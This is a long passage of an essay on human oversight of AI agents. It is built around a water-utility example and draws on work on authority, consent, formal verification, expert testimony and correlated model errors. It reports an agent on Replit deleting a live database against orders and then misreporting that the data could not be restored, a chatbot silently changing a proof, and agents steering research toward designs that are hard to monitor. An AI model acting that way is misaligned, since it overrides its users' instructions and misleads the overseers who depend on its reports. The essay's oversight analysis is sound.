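A boss who knows the values picks the best project. A boss who doesn't know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is good on average and choosing blindly could be disastrous. Ignoring the cost of finding out, the boss can expect

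*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Rubber-stamping isn't laziness in this model. It is the best an uninformed boss can do.

Suppose the duty manager understands 5% of requests well enough to judge them, the AI agent understands 90%, α is 0.8 and the best action is worth 10 points. The manager really decides in 5% of cases and ratifies the agent's choice in about 86%. In the rest, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The right to decide changes the outcome only when both are informed and want different things, so, if each knows as much as before, giving up that right would cost the manager

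*E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B* = 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.09 points

If the manager understood half of the requests, the right would be worth ten times as much.

Aghion and Tirole show that bosses lose real authority when they are overloaded or when a decision is urgent, and the duty manager faces both. Aghion and Tirole also find that firms benefit from overloading bosses somewhat, because subordinates put in more effort when they expect fewer objections. That benefit presumably doesn't apply to an AI agent, which doesn't need the encouragement to read its file.

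A manager who only ratifies an agent's choices won't catch its mistakes, even if the agent is honest and wants what the manager wants. For such an agent, α should be close to 1, but the model assumes that an informed subordinate is never wrong, and a real agent can be.

The right to decide can be valuable even to someone who understands very little. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if one of the projects would cause a loss, and the subordinate can prove which one, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the losing project. The duty manager could do this without knowing any chemistry by saying, "I won't approve the switch until you show me that the sample pipes passed." The manager only has to know that the switch might do serious harm and what would count as proof that it won't.

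They also describe *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate goes ahead and the boss can reverse the decision later. Reversing it has drawbacks, so the boss steps in only when the stakes justify them. This would work for most of the agent's forty daily requests, since the manager can correct a slightly wrong dose the next day, but not for requests that could expose people to lead, since the manager can't reverse the exposure once they have drunk the water.

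*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this theory to AI and warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and people may hold the approver responsible for something the approver couldn't control. This may already be happening in AI development. Pistillo and colleagues quote one AI company's warning that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

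### The least an overseer has to grasp

Millum and Bromwich think that people who consent have to understand three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. For an overseer, "what" needs spelling out, because the answer is supposed to help stop bad plans. A reasonable minimum has five parts:

| The overseer grasps | In the water example | What can happen otherwise |
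|---|---|---|
| The options | Switch now, test first or keep chlorine | The manager refuses a plan worth testing |
| The main stakes | By-products, lead and dialysis patients | The manager approves because of the by-products alone |
| What nobody can undo | The harm from lead that people have drunk | The manager treats the switch as a trial run |
| How uncertain the agent is | The 10% is an estimate, because nobody knows how much scale the pipes carry | The manager sees no reason for a test |
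| That refusal is possible | The city can keep chlorine while the manager asks for more | The manager says yes whatever the report contains |

The manager can have the minimum understanding without knowing about lead dioxide. That understanding is enough to give different answers to plans with different stakes, but not to notice a mistake in the agent's chemistry. To guard against such mistakes, the manager has to check the agent's claims or have reason to trust them.

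An approver may need to be told that they can refuse, even if this seems obvious. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska cite a malaria vaccine trial in Mali in which 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones. A duty manager may also feel that refusing isn't a real choice if the plant has to wait for every answer and colleagues approve nearly everything.

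The 180-word report covers most of this list. It leaves out what nobody can undo, and it doesn't tell the manager what happens in the meantime. Two more sentences would fix that:

> If lead reached people's taps, going back to chlorine would not undo the harm. Nothing will change until you answer, and you can refuse or ask for more time.

The agent could then ask the manager to restate the main points, which would reveal more than asking whether everything was clear.

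### Decisions that are too hard even for this

Nobody can absorb even five points for each of forty requests a day, or in the thirty seconds before a pump fails. In other cases the overseer can't grasp the stakes at all. Pistillo and colleagues worry, for example, that an agent could steer a company's research toward AI designs that will be hard to monitor later, and a manager approving a single experiment might see no sign of this.

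For routine requests, the overseer can decide once about a whole class of actions. Faden and Beauchamp allow people to authorize broadly, within general guidelines, and even think that a patient could autonomously hand all treatment decisions to a doctor. The duty manager could let the agent adjust doses within fixed limits. The manager would still need to know the worst that could happen within those limits, but would only have to learn it once. Adding a new chemical would fall outside those limits. Similarly, in medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a busy nurse doesn't owe anyone a long account of the risks of a needle prick, while risky or life-changing treatments require much more explanation.

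When the stakes are too hard to grasp, the overseer can at least know that they don't understand them. The encyclopedia cites some philosophers who argue that consent remains valid if patients realize how little they understand and choose the treatment anyway. The duty manager could approve on that basis too, but the log should record that the manager relied on the agent, so that nobody later mistakes the approval for an independent judgment of the plan.

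When people don't understand everything on the list, it would be easier to shorten the list. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who had agreed on what people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors didn't understand all of it, even after reviewing the material and retaking the test. On several points, more than 30% of the experts were now unwilling to exclude people who had failed. They may have realized that the original list was too long, as Millum and Bromwich's argument suggests, or they may have just adjusted the standard to fit the results. A company with a backlog of requests would have a stronger motive than the panel to shorten its list.

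If nobody can undo a plan and an overseer can't understand its main stakes even with help, the overseer should refuse it or pass the decision to someone who can understand them. In the water example, that might be a corrosion chemist at another utility. The chemist could understand within a few minutes why the pipe test matters, but would have to learn about the dialysis clinic from the manager.

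## Checking a claim without following the reasoning

The duty manager can't judge the agent's chemistry, but can have a laboratory run chloraminated water through an old lead pipe and measure how much lead it picks up. A test like this can give grounds for approval even if the manager can't follow the agent's reasoning.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 might divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and succeed on the 24th try, with 89. Someone who is told the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found or whether the person who gave it is honest. A *checkable claim* is a claim the overseer can test like this, without following the reasoning that led to it.

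Some claims have no such shortcut. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. If an AI system claims that there is a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the path by tracing it. If it goes through a wall, it is wrong, but there may still be another way out. To check a claim that there is *no* way out, a person may have to search the whole maze.

### The water report, claim by claim

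An overseer can break a decision report into claims and look for a test of each one:

| Claim | Test | Time needed | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloramine cuts by-products by 40% | Treat samples of the city's water both ways and measure | Days | Whether the figure holds in other seasons |
| The switch could release lead | Run chloraminated water through sample pipes | 90 days | Whether the city's other pipes are like the samples |
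| The dialysis clinic has no filter | Call the clinic | Minutes | Whether anyone has dialysis at home |
| A nearby city switched without trouble | Ask for its lead measurements from before and after | A day or two | Whether its pipes had the same coating |
| The chance of a release is 10% | None for a single city | | Everything except 0% and 100% |
| No other risk matters | No short test | | Nearly everything |

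The calculations so far assume that the pipe test always gives the right answer, but a real test can miss the problem. If a tenth of the city's lead pipes carry enough of the coating to release lead, testing one pipe picked at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The laboratory would need to test 29 pipes to bring that chance below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. The manager can ask how many pipes the laboratory will test, and who picked them, without knowing any chemistry.

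The pipe test also can't show that 10% was the right estimate, because either result is compatible with it. Only a long record of similar estimates could show that. But the manager doesn't need the exact figure, since testing is the best choice over a wide range of risks.

The last claim is the most troublesome. To confirm it, the manager would have to rule out risks that nobody has listed. The manager can pay a reviewer to look for one, but finding nothing proves little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the report leaves out something important, and the reviewer would find it half of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls only to 11%:

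0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

Effects that take years are also hard to check. If chloramine slowly weakened the rubber seals in the city's pumps, a 90-day test would probably miss it. The laboratory could speed up the test with hot, concentrated chloramine, but then somebody has to judge whether a month of that is equivalent to ten years in a pump, which is again a question about chemistry.

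### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics has the strongest checks of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. It was used in two very large results in October 2026.

The first result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Checking one choice takes a single pass through the list, but 30 letters allow more than a billion choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* letters, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. This would make finding a solution much slower than checking one as *n* grows. OpenAI's AI disproved the hypothesis with a faster method and a Lean proof.

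Within days, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Long before Lean, mathematicians accepted results whose proofs they hadn't followed. In an earlier post on the same blog, Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous theorems and trusted their authors and whoever else had read them. A Lean proof replaces much of that trust with a check that anyone with a big enough computer can repeat.

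The second result is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The project found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

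The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines, and nobody needs to read most of them to accept the theorem. But somebody has to read the *statement*, including the definitions it depends on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, puts the crucial definitions at about 5,600 lines, or roughly one line in 7,700. Even so, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

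### When the checked statement is the wrong one

Xena shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural two-line version in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and since 0 + 0 = 0, that version is false. A mistake like this shows up when the proof fails, so the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the agents proved it.

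Other mistakes make a statement *easier* to prove, so the proof still passes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a highest point. A careless translation into Lean might express only that, for every point, some point is at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. In a pilot study with graduate-level mathematics, 19% of an AI system's translations changed the meaning in some way. The first test in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) checked only whether a Lean file ran without errors, and all five files that passed were empty.

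Expert readers miss such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed every translation. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations and missing assumptions in seven of the papers. *M2F* (2026) relies on human experts for the final check, because an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the statement. Human and AI reviewers can each catch mistakes the other misses, so both should probably check an important statement.

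A correct statement can still leave out what the reader cares about. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement for 3-SAT and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Szeider also calculated that the new method is no different from trying every choice for any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers everything a computer could store. The theorem matters a great deal to theorists, but it wouldn't help an engineer solve 3-SAT problems faster.

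The same thing happens with software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a proof of a program's correctness guarantees only that the program meets its *specification*, the written list of what it must do. Suppose the water agent proves that its dosing program can never push lead or by-products above the legal limits. That proof doesn't protect dialysis patients if nobody included them in the specification. The manager should therefore spend the ten minutes checking the specification, which is short and about things the manager understands, for bad outcomes it would allow.

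Checking a conclusion also doesn't check the explanation given for it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim about a polynomial with a faulty proof, which wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the result passed. Someone who saw only that it passed might have believed the faulty proof. Likewise, if the sample pipes release no lead, the switch is probably safe for the pipes, but the agent's explanation to the manager could still be wrong. That matters if the manager later relies on the explanation for another decision, such as whether to change the water's acidity.

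### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Most explanations of AI advice don't help people check it. A system that predicts whether someone will commit another crime might show which facts influenced it most, but a reader can't use that list to find out whether the prediction is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice (*overreliance*) are often making a sensible choice about effort. In rough form, a check is worth making when

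chance of an error × chance the check catches it × value of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose 1% of the agent's dose changes are wrong, a check catches 90% of these, and each one caught saves an hour of work. A check then saves 32 seconds on average, so a manager can reasonably skip one that takes two minutes, but would do better to ask for one that takes ten seconds. This calculation is unreliable for the ammonia request, because the manager doesn't know how much is at stake.

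Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had done about as well (83.5%). In the first experiment, 340 people saw the suggestion either alone or with its path highlighted. Half worked on easy and medium mazes, and half on hard mazes of 50 by 50 squares.

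Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the hard mazes. It made no clear difference in the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. In later experiments, explanations worked better when they were easier to check, and a highlighted path is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers.

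These mazes were a favorable test because whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path would find the mistake. Readers can't spot an error in a sentence about lead dioxide just by looking at the sentence.

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in only five tasks let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, a person working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the pair did no better. In the remaining three, the pair did better, but it also did so when the AI gave only a suggestion and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

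Newer studies suggest that people need something outside the AI's own argument to check it against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately overall, when they also saw either passages from source documents or a language model's explanation. But those who saw the explanations were worse at spotting the AI's errors. Unlike the passages, the explanations recommended a verdict as well as giving information.

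*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a more reassuring result from a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. Explanations didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation, and people often used the evidence to recognize explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. But people who are already careful may look for evidence, so this doesn't show that the evidence made them careful.

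The overseer has to use the evidence on the screen to check the claim. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The clinic's phone number would help the duty manager more than another paragraph about why the clinic matters, provided the manager calls it.

### Approving one exact action

A check is useful only if the agent then does what the overseer checked. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how software can tie an approval to one exact action:

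1. The agent prepares the action without running it, listing the targets, the values, the timing and the conditions that must hold.
2. The software calculates a *digest* of this list, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes.
3. The person approves that digest. The approval works only once and expires, in the example after 15 minutes.
4. Just before the action runs, the software recalculates the digest and rechecks the conditions. If anything has changed, it stops and the agent has to ask again.
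5. Afterwards, the software records what happened and compares it with the real state of the world.

The last step is needed because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. According to the slides, in July 2025 an agent on Replit, a programming platform, erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but restoring it worked.

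With this method, the duty manager could give approval in March for an ammonia feed of 0.5 mg/L, on the condition that the laboratory first records a pass for every sample pipe and the clinic confirms its new filter. The software would not start the feed without both records, so the manager wouldn't have to remember in June to ask how the pipe test went. A fifteen-minute time limit would be far too short for such an approval, so the conditions have to replace it.

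The digest has to cover everything that matters. A digest of the command "python3 setup.py" stays the same if someone rewrites the script, so the list should also include a digest of the script. This method guarantees only that the plant will carry out the request exactly, even if the manager misunderstood it.

### Trying a plan on a small scale

An overseer can also let the agent try something and look at the result, which works well for small changes that are easy to undo. In UT Austin's slides, an agent can edit its own working copy of a program without asking, but it needs a person's exact approval for consequential actions such as sending email. The slides suggest having two people approve anything irreversible. The duty manager could let the agent adjust a pump for a day and compare the pressure with what the agent predicted.

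Good results from a few trials don't rule out rare failures. Even if one dose change in 33 caused trouble, 100 changes in a row would still cause none about 5% of the time. Harm can also take a long time to show up in measurements. In Washington, the official samples took about 19 months to show a lead problem, but the untreated pipes in the Washington University test showed one within days. A trial of the same length could therefore catch the problem or miss it, depending on where someone measures.

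Some trials only look reversible. If the manager switched one district to chloramine for a month, going back to chlorine wouldn't undo any harm from lead. The protective scale would also have begun to dissolve, and might take more than a year to grow back.

The claim that a change can be undone therefore also needs checking before anyone relies on it. The agent on Replit wrongly reported that a loss was permanent, but an agent that wrongly believes a change is reversible is more dangerous, because the overseer may approve the change with little scrutiny. The laboratory could test this too, by switching a few sample pipes back to chlorine and measuring how long the lead takes to fall. If it takes a year, the one-month trial in one district could not be quickly undone.

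## How a novice can judge an expert

A laboratory can test sample pipes, but it can't test whether the agent read its file competently or weighed the evidence sensibly. The duty manager has to decide whom to believe about that.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that a layperson who relies on an expert hasn't done the research, usually couldn't do it, can't judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson can still believe the expert rationally, if they have good reasons to believe *that the expert has good reasons*. A manager with no evidence about lead dioxide may still have plenty of evidence that a certain chemist has studied it for twenty years. Hardwig writes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because the layperson's own opinion would be cruder and less reliable.

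It is harder to say where laypeople get those reasons. Hardwig admits that they can spot only the more obvious quacks. They can ask a second expert about the first, but then they are relying on the second, and the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful, even when two apparent experts disagree. Suppose the agent recommends testing the pipes, and a consultant hired by the city recommends switching to chloramine now. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between them: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

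### Watching an argument from outside

Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's points. Suppose the consultant mentions the nearby city that switched without trouble, and the agent replies that the city's pipes may never have had the coating. If the agent answers each of the consultant's points and the consultant answers none of the agent's, that is some evidence that the agent knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to how quick and smooth the answers are, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can answer that way too.

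Having an answer to every objection is weaker evidence of expertise when the expert is an AI system. A person usually needs years of study to do this, but a language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds, whether or not a good reply exists. The manager would do better to check the statements that an outsider can verify, such as whether the clinic has a filter. An adviser who gets several of those wrong probably deserves less trust on the chemistry.

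### When a second opinion adds nothing

If ten experts side with the agent and two with the consultant, it seems natural to go with the ten. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to show when this is a mistake. Suppose an expert called X believes a claim H. The strength of that evidence is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, believes H too, the novice should multiply this by

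P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is X's disciple and believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the novice multiplies the odds that X is right by 1 and learns nothing from Y's agreement. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong.

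In the water example, suppose the manager initially puts the risk of lead at 10% and asks some advisers whether the switch is safe. Each adviser calls about 80% of safe cities safe, and also 20% of dangerous ones. With the earlier values, and ignoring the dialysis clinic, testing is better than switching now unless the risk is below 1.5%.

| What the manager hears | Risk of lead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
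| Nothing yet | 10% | Test |
| One adviser says "safe" | 2.7% | Test |
| Two independent advisers say "safe" | 0.7% | Switch now |
| One adviser and nine disciples say "safe" | 2.7% | Test |

A manager who mistakes a disciple for an independent adviser would switch at a risk of 2.7%, losing about 2.4 points on average.

Copies of one AI model aren't quite disciples, because they sometimes give different answers to the same question. Suppose that when the first copy answers "safe", the second gives the same answer 95% of the time if the city is safe and 85% of the time if it is dangerous. The second copy's agreement then lowers the estimated risk only from 2.7% to 2.4%, so the manager should still test.

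A second adviser's agreement can add evidence even if the first adviser influenced it. Goldman requires that the second would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong. A chemist who checks the agent's report for mistakes and then endorses it meets this requirement if the chemist would have objected to a bad report.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence each other may assume they are independent. Goldman disagrees, because people in one field often learn from the same few teachers. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception to the principle is a disciple who chose the guru carefully from many candidates. The disciple's belief is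 then some evidence that the guru is reliable, though it adds nothing for someone who already knows how reliable the guru is. This exception doesn't apply to copies of a model, because a copy doesn't choose which model it is copied from.

### How many opinions a panel of models has

Some AI system designs rely on copies of a model making independent mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes they do because each copy uses a different random seed, which varies its answers. But random seeds don't change what a model learned in training, so they can't remove a misconception that all the copies share.

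Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They calculate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches a standard formula:

equivalent number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

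Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is their average correlation. When *r* is 0.21, the result stays below five no matter how many judges there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the ceiling lower, between 2.3 and 3.1 depending on the data.

Choosing only the best models doesn't stop judges from making related errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that errors were more closely related among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer.

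A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A novice may not know in advance which model is best, so voting could still beat picking one at random.

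The manager should collect each model's answer before that model sees the others'. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that three rounds of debate improved accuracy only a little and produced more unanimous wrong answers than having each model reconsider alone. Some of that agreement may be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that, in three of the four models it tested, agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still carried signs of their original premise in their internal activity.

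Giving advisers different evidence would probably help more than using different models. If one adviser reads the file and another cuts open a few old pipes, a misleading page in the file can't fool them both.

### Credentials and accountability

Goldman treats a degree or license as another form of agreement, because it shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was in serious doubt despite their credentials.

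*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) ranks scientific expertise in eight steps. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, and scientists from other fields with a relevant skill such as statistics. Above them are people with a doctorate in the field, active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and leaders of the field. The weight given to testimony should rise most steeply over the last three steps.

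An AI system isn't on this ladder, and its closest equivalent to a degree is a score on a standard test, which is harder to interpret than a person's exam result. Someone who passes an exam in corrosion chemistry can usually also tell when a pipe record looks wrong, because people tend to learn the two together, but a model might have one ability without the other. The score also comes from a particular version of the model, and the manager's agent may be running a newer one with different tools and a 2,000-page file.

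Anderson thinks a trustworthy expert has to know the subject, be honest, and answer to other experts. Signs of dishonesty include taking money from someone with a stake in the answer, using data selectively, and repeatedly misrepresenting opponents. Signs of avoiding accountability include refusing, without a good reason, to share data and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.

A layperson can sometimes recognize that last fault without knowing the subject. In one of Anderson's examples, someone who rejects evolution claims that there are no fossils between one species and another. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the other person just repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist. If the person had replied, falsely, that two of the fossils were reptiles, they would have passed this test, because the reply would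 have had the form of an answer. Language models are very good at writing replies that have this form, so most of them would pass too.

Anderson also tells laypeople to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgment if there isn't one. She thinks a high school education and some web searches are enough to do this, and uses climate change as her example. In a 2004 survey, Naomi Oreskes found that 75% of the papers she examined endorsed or took for granted the idea that people were warming the planet, and none rejected it.

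Climate change may be an unusually easy case, since thousands of scientists had studied it and leading bodies had published summaries. There is no such report on one city's pipes. The manager could find out whether corrosion chemists agree that chloramine *can* release lead, but would still need someone to judge how likely that is in this city. Suspending judgment doesn't settle what to do, because keeping the chlorine is also a choice.

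### How far interests can diverge before talk is useless

Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports paid for by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Some of this gap may be because companies mostly fund studies they expect to go well.

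An expert can be biased without bad faith or a financial interest. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because the novice then hears it from every expert. An AI system could be biased too, since its developer has products to sell and its training may have rewarded whatever got approved. Every copy of the model would share that bias, and a manager can't look it up the way they could look up who paid for a study.

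In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can believe when the speaker's interests differ from their own. In their model, called *cheap talk*, the speaker can lie without penalty and the listener can't check the speaker's claims.

Suppose a contractor knows what share of a city's repair budget its lead pipes need, and any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The contractor always wants the city to spend 10 percentage points more than the pipes need. If the city manager believed the contractor's figures, the contractor would add 10 points to each one. A manager who knew this would subtract 10 points, so the contractor would add more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

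The manager can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the contractor says only whether the pipes need less or more than 30% of the budget, and the manager then spends the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. If the pipes really need 25%, the contractor would like 35%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the contractor does best by truthfully saying "less". If they need 35%, the contractor would like 45%, which is closer to 65%, and truthfully says "more". The manager learns more when the answer is "less", because 0–30% is a narrower range than 30–100%.

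In general, if the speaker wants *b* more than the listener on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of different messages that the listener can believe is at most the largest *N* for which

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1

| How much more the speaker wants | Most messages the listener can believe |
|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 1, so talk conveys nothing |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 1 point | 7 |
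| Nothing | No limit |

Even a speaker who wants just one point more can't credibly give an exact figure. An honest agent that shares the manager's aims can, but only if the manager knows it is honest and shares those aims. Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows how far the speaker's interests diverge from their own, but a manager usually doesn't know this about an AI system. A manager who suspects a gap of 10 points may treat an honest, exact report as if it were vague. If the agent offers something the manager can check, such as the pipe test, the manager doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

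### Track records that outsiders can read

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge a claim when an expert makes it can sometimes check it later, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they know something, without learning any astronomy.

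You may not understand why a mechanic replaced a part, but you can tell that the car now starts. Success is especially convincing when there were many ways to be wrong, as there were when engineers first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon. A novice can also place some trust in people trained or recommended by proven experts.

An AI agent can build a track record much faster than a person can. At forty requests a day, the water agent makes 14,600 a year, and the manager can compare many of its predictions about doses and pressures with the next day's readings. But the record has to beat a simple rule, because if 97% of requests are harmless, an agent that called every request harmless would be right 97% of the time. If the agent states probabilities, the manager should also check whether events it called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

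The agent's good record on doses is weak evidence that its judgment about lead is sound. It gets feedback on its doses every day, so it can correct its mistakes, but it may never have seen what happens after a change of disinfectant. Developers also often train models on problems whose answers they can check automatically, which may make the models better at those problems than at others. So when people most need to trust an expert's judgment because they can't check it, the record they have comes mostly from questions whose answers can be checked.

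The city could narrow the gap by giving the agent other cities' records from just before they changed disinfectant, and checking whether it predicts which ones had trouble with lead. The test should use cities whose results were never made public. Washington would be a poor choice, because the model has probably read what happened there.

People also have to learn from the record, and even professionals can fail to do so. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients and saw who recovered, which was enough to show that the classification was wrong, but they kept judging the treatment by the AI's labels. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors didn't notice that either. They seemed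 no better at noticing the AI's mistakes than laypeople in an earlier study.

### Fields where only experts can recognize experts

Some fields may never produce results that outsiders can check. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if novices have no test for expertise in it and it isn't linked to any field where they do. Most people can't judge a particle physicist, but particle physics isn't an island because nuclear engineers rely on it, and people can see that nuclear reactors work. Morality and art are more likely candidates. Someone with bad moral judgment won't recognize good moral advice, and no visible failure will reveal the mistake.

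Michael Cholbi concluded in 2007 that the only people who can recognize a moral expert are those who don't need one. Nguyen replies that most people fall somewhere between those who can recognize an expert and those who need one. You could reasonably take advice in an emergency from a friend who usually reaches the same moral conclusions as you, only much faster. You can even recognize that someone is better at moral reasoning than you if they keep raising points that you had missed but can see are important once you hear them.

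But Nguyen remains pessimistic about people whose judgment is badly wrong to begin with. A racist will tend to choose racist advisers, who will confirm the racist's views and make them more extreme. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and argues that it can trap even careful, sincere people. One proposed escape is to listen to everyone equally, but in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models this helped only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

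Nguyen concedes that perfect islands may not exist and that isolation is a matter of degree, so an outsider may often find some link to a field with visible results. A person's moral judgment is also rarely wrong about everything, so somebody with a blind spot about one group of people can still recognize a friend's good sense on other matters, and then listen to that friend about the blind spot.

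In the water example, a laboratory can measure lead, so the chemistry isn't an island. Weighing a risk to dialysis patients against cancers caused by by-products may be one, because no measurement will show that the agent weighed them correctly. The manager will therefore tend to trust an agent whose weights resemble their own. If the agent also learns from what the manager approves, its advice could drift toward the manager's existing views, and the manager might take the growing agreement as a sign that the agent is wise.

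### What people do when a label says "AI"

People often judge advice by a much cruder cue, namely whether it comes from a person or a machine. The Debrief describes an experiment in which more than 400 people rated science posts from social media. Labeling a post as AI-generated could make misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

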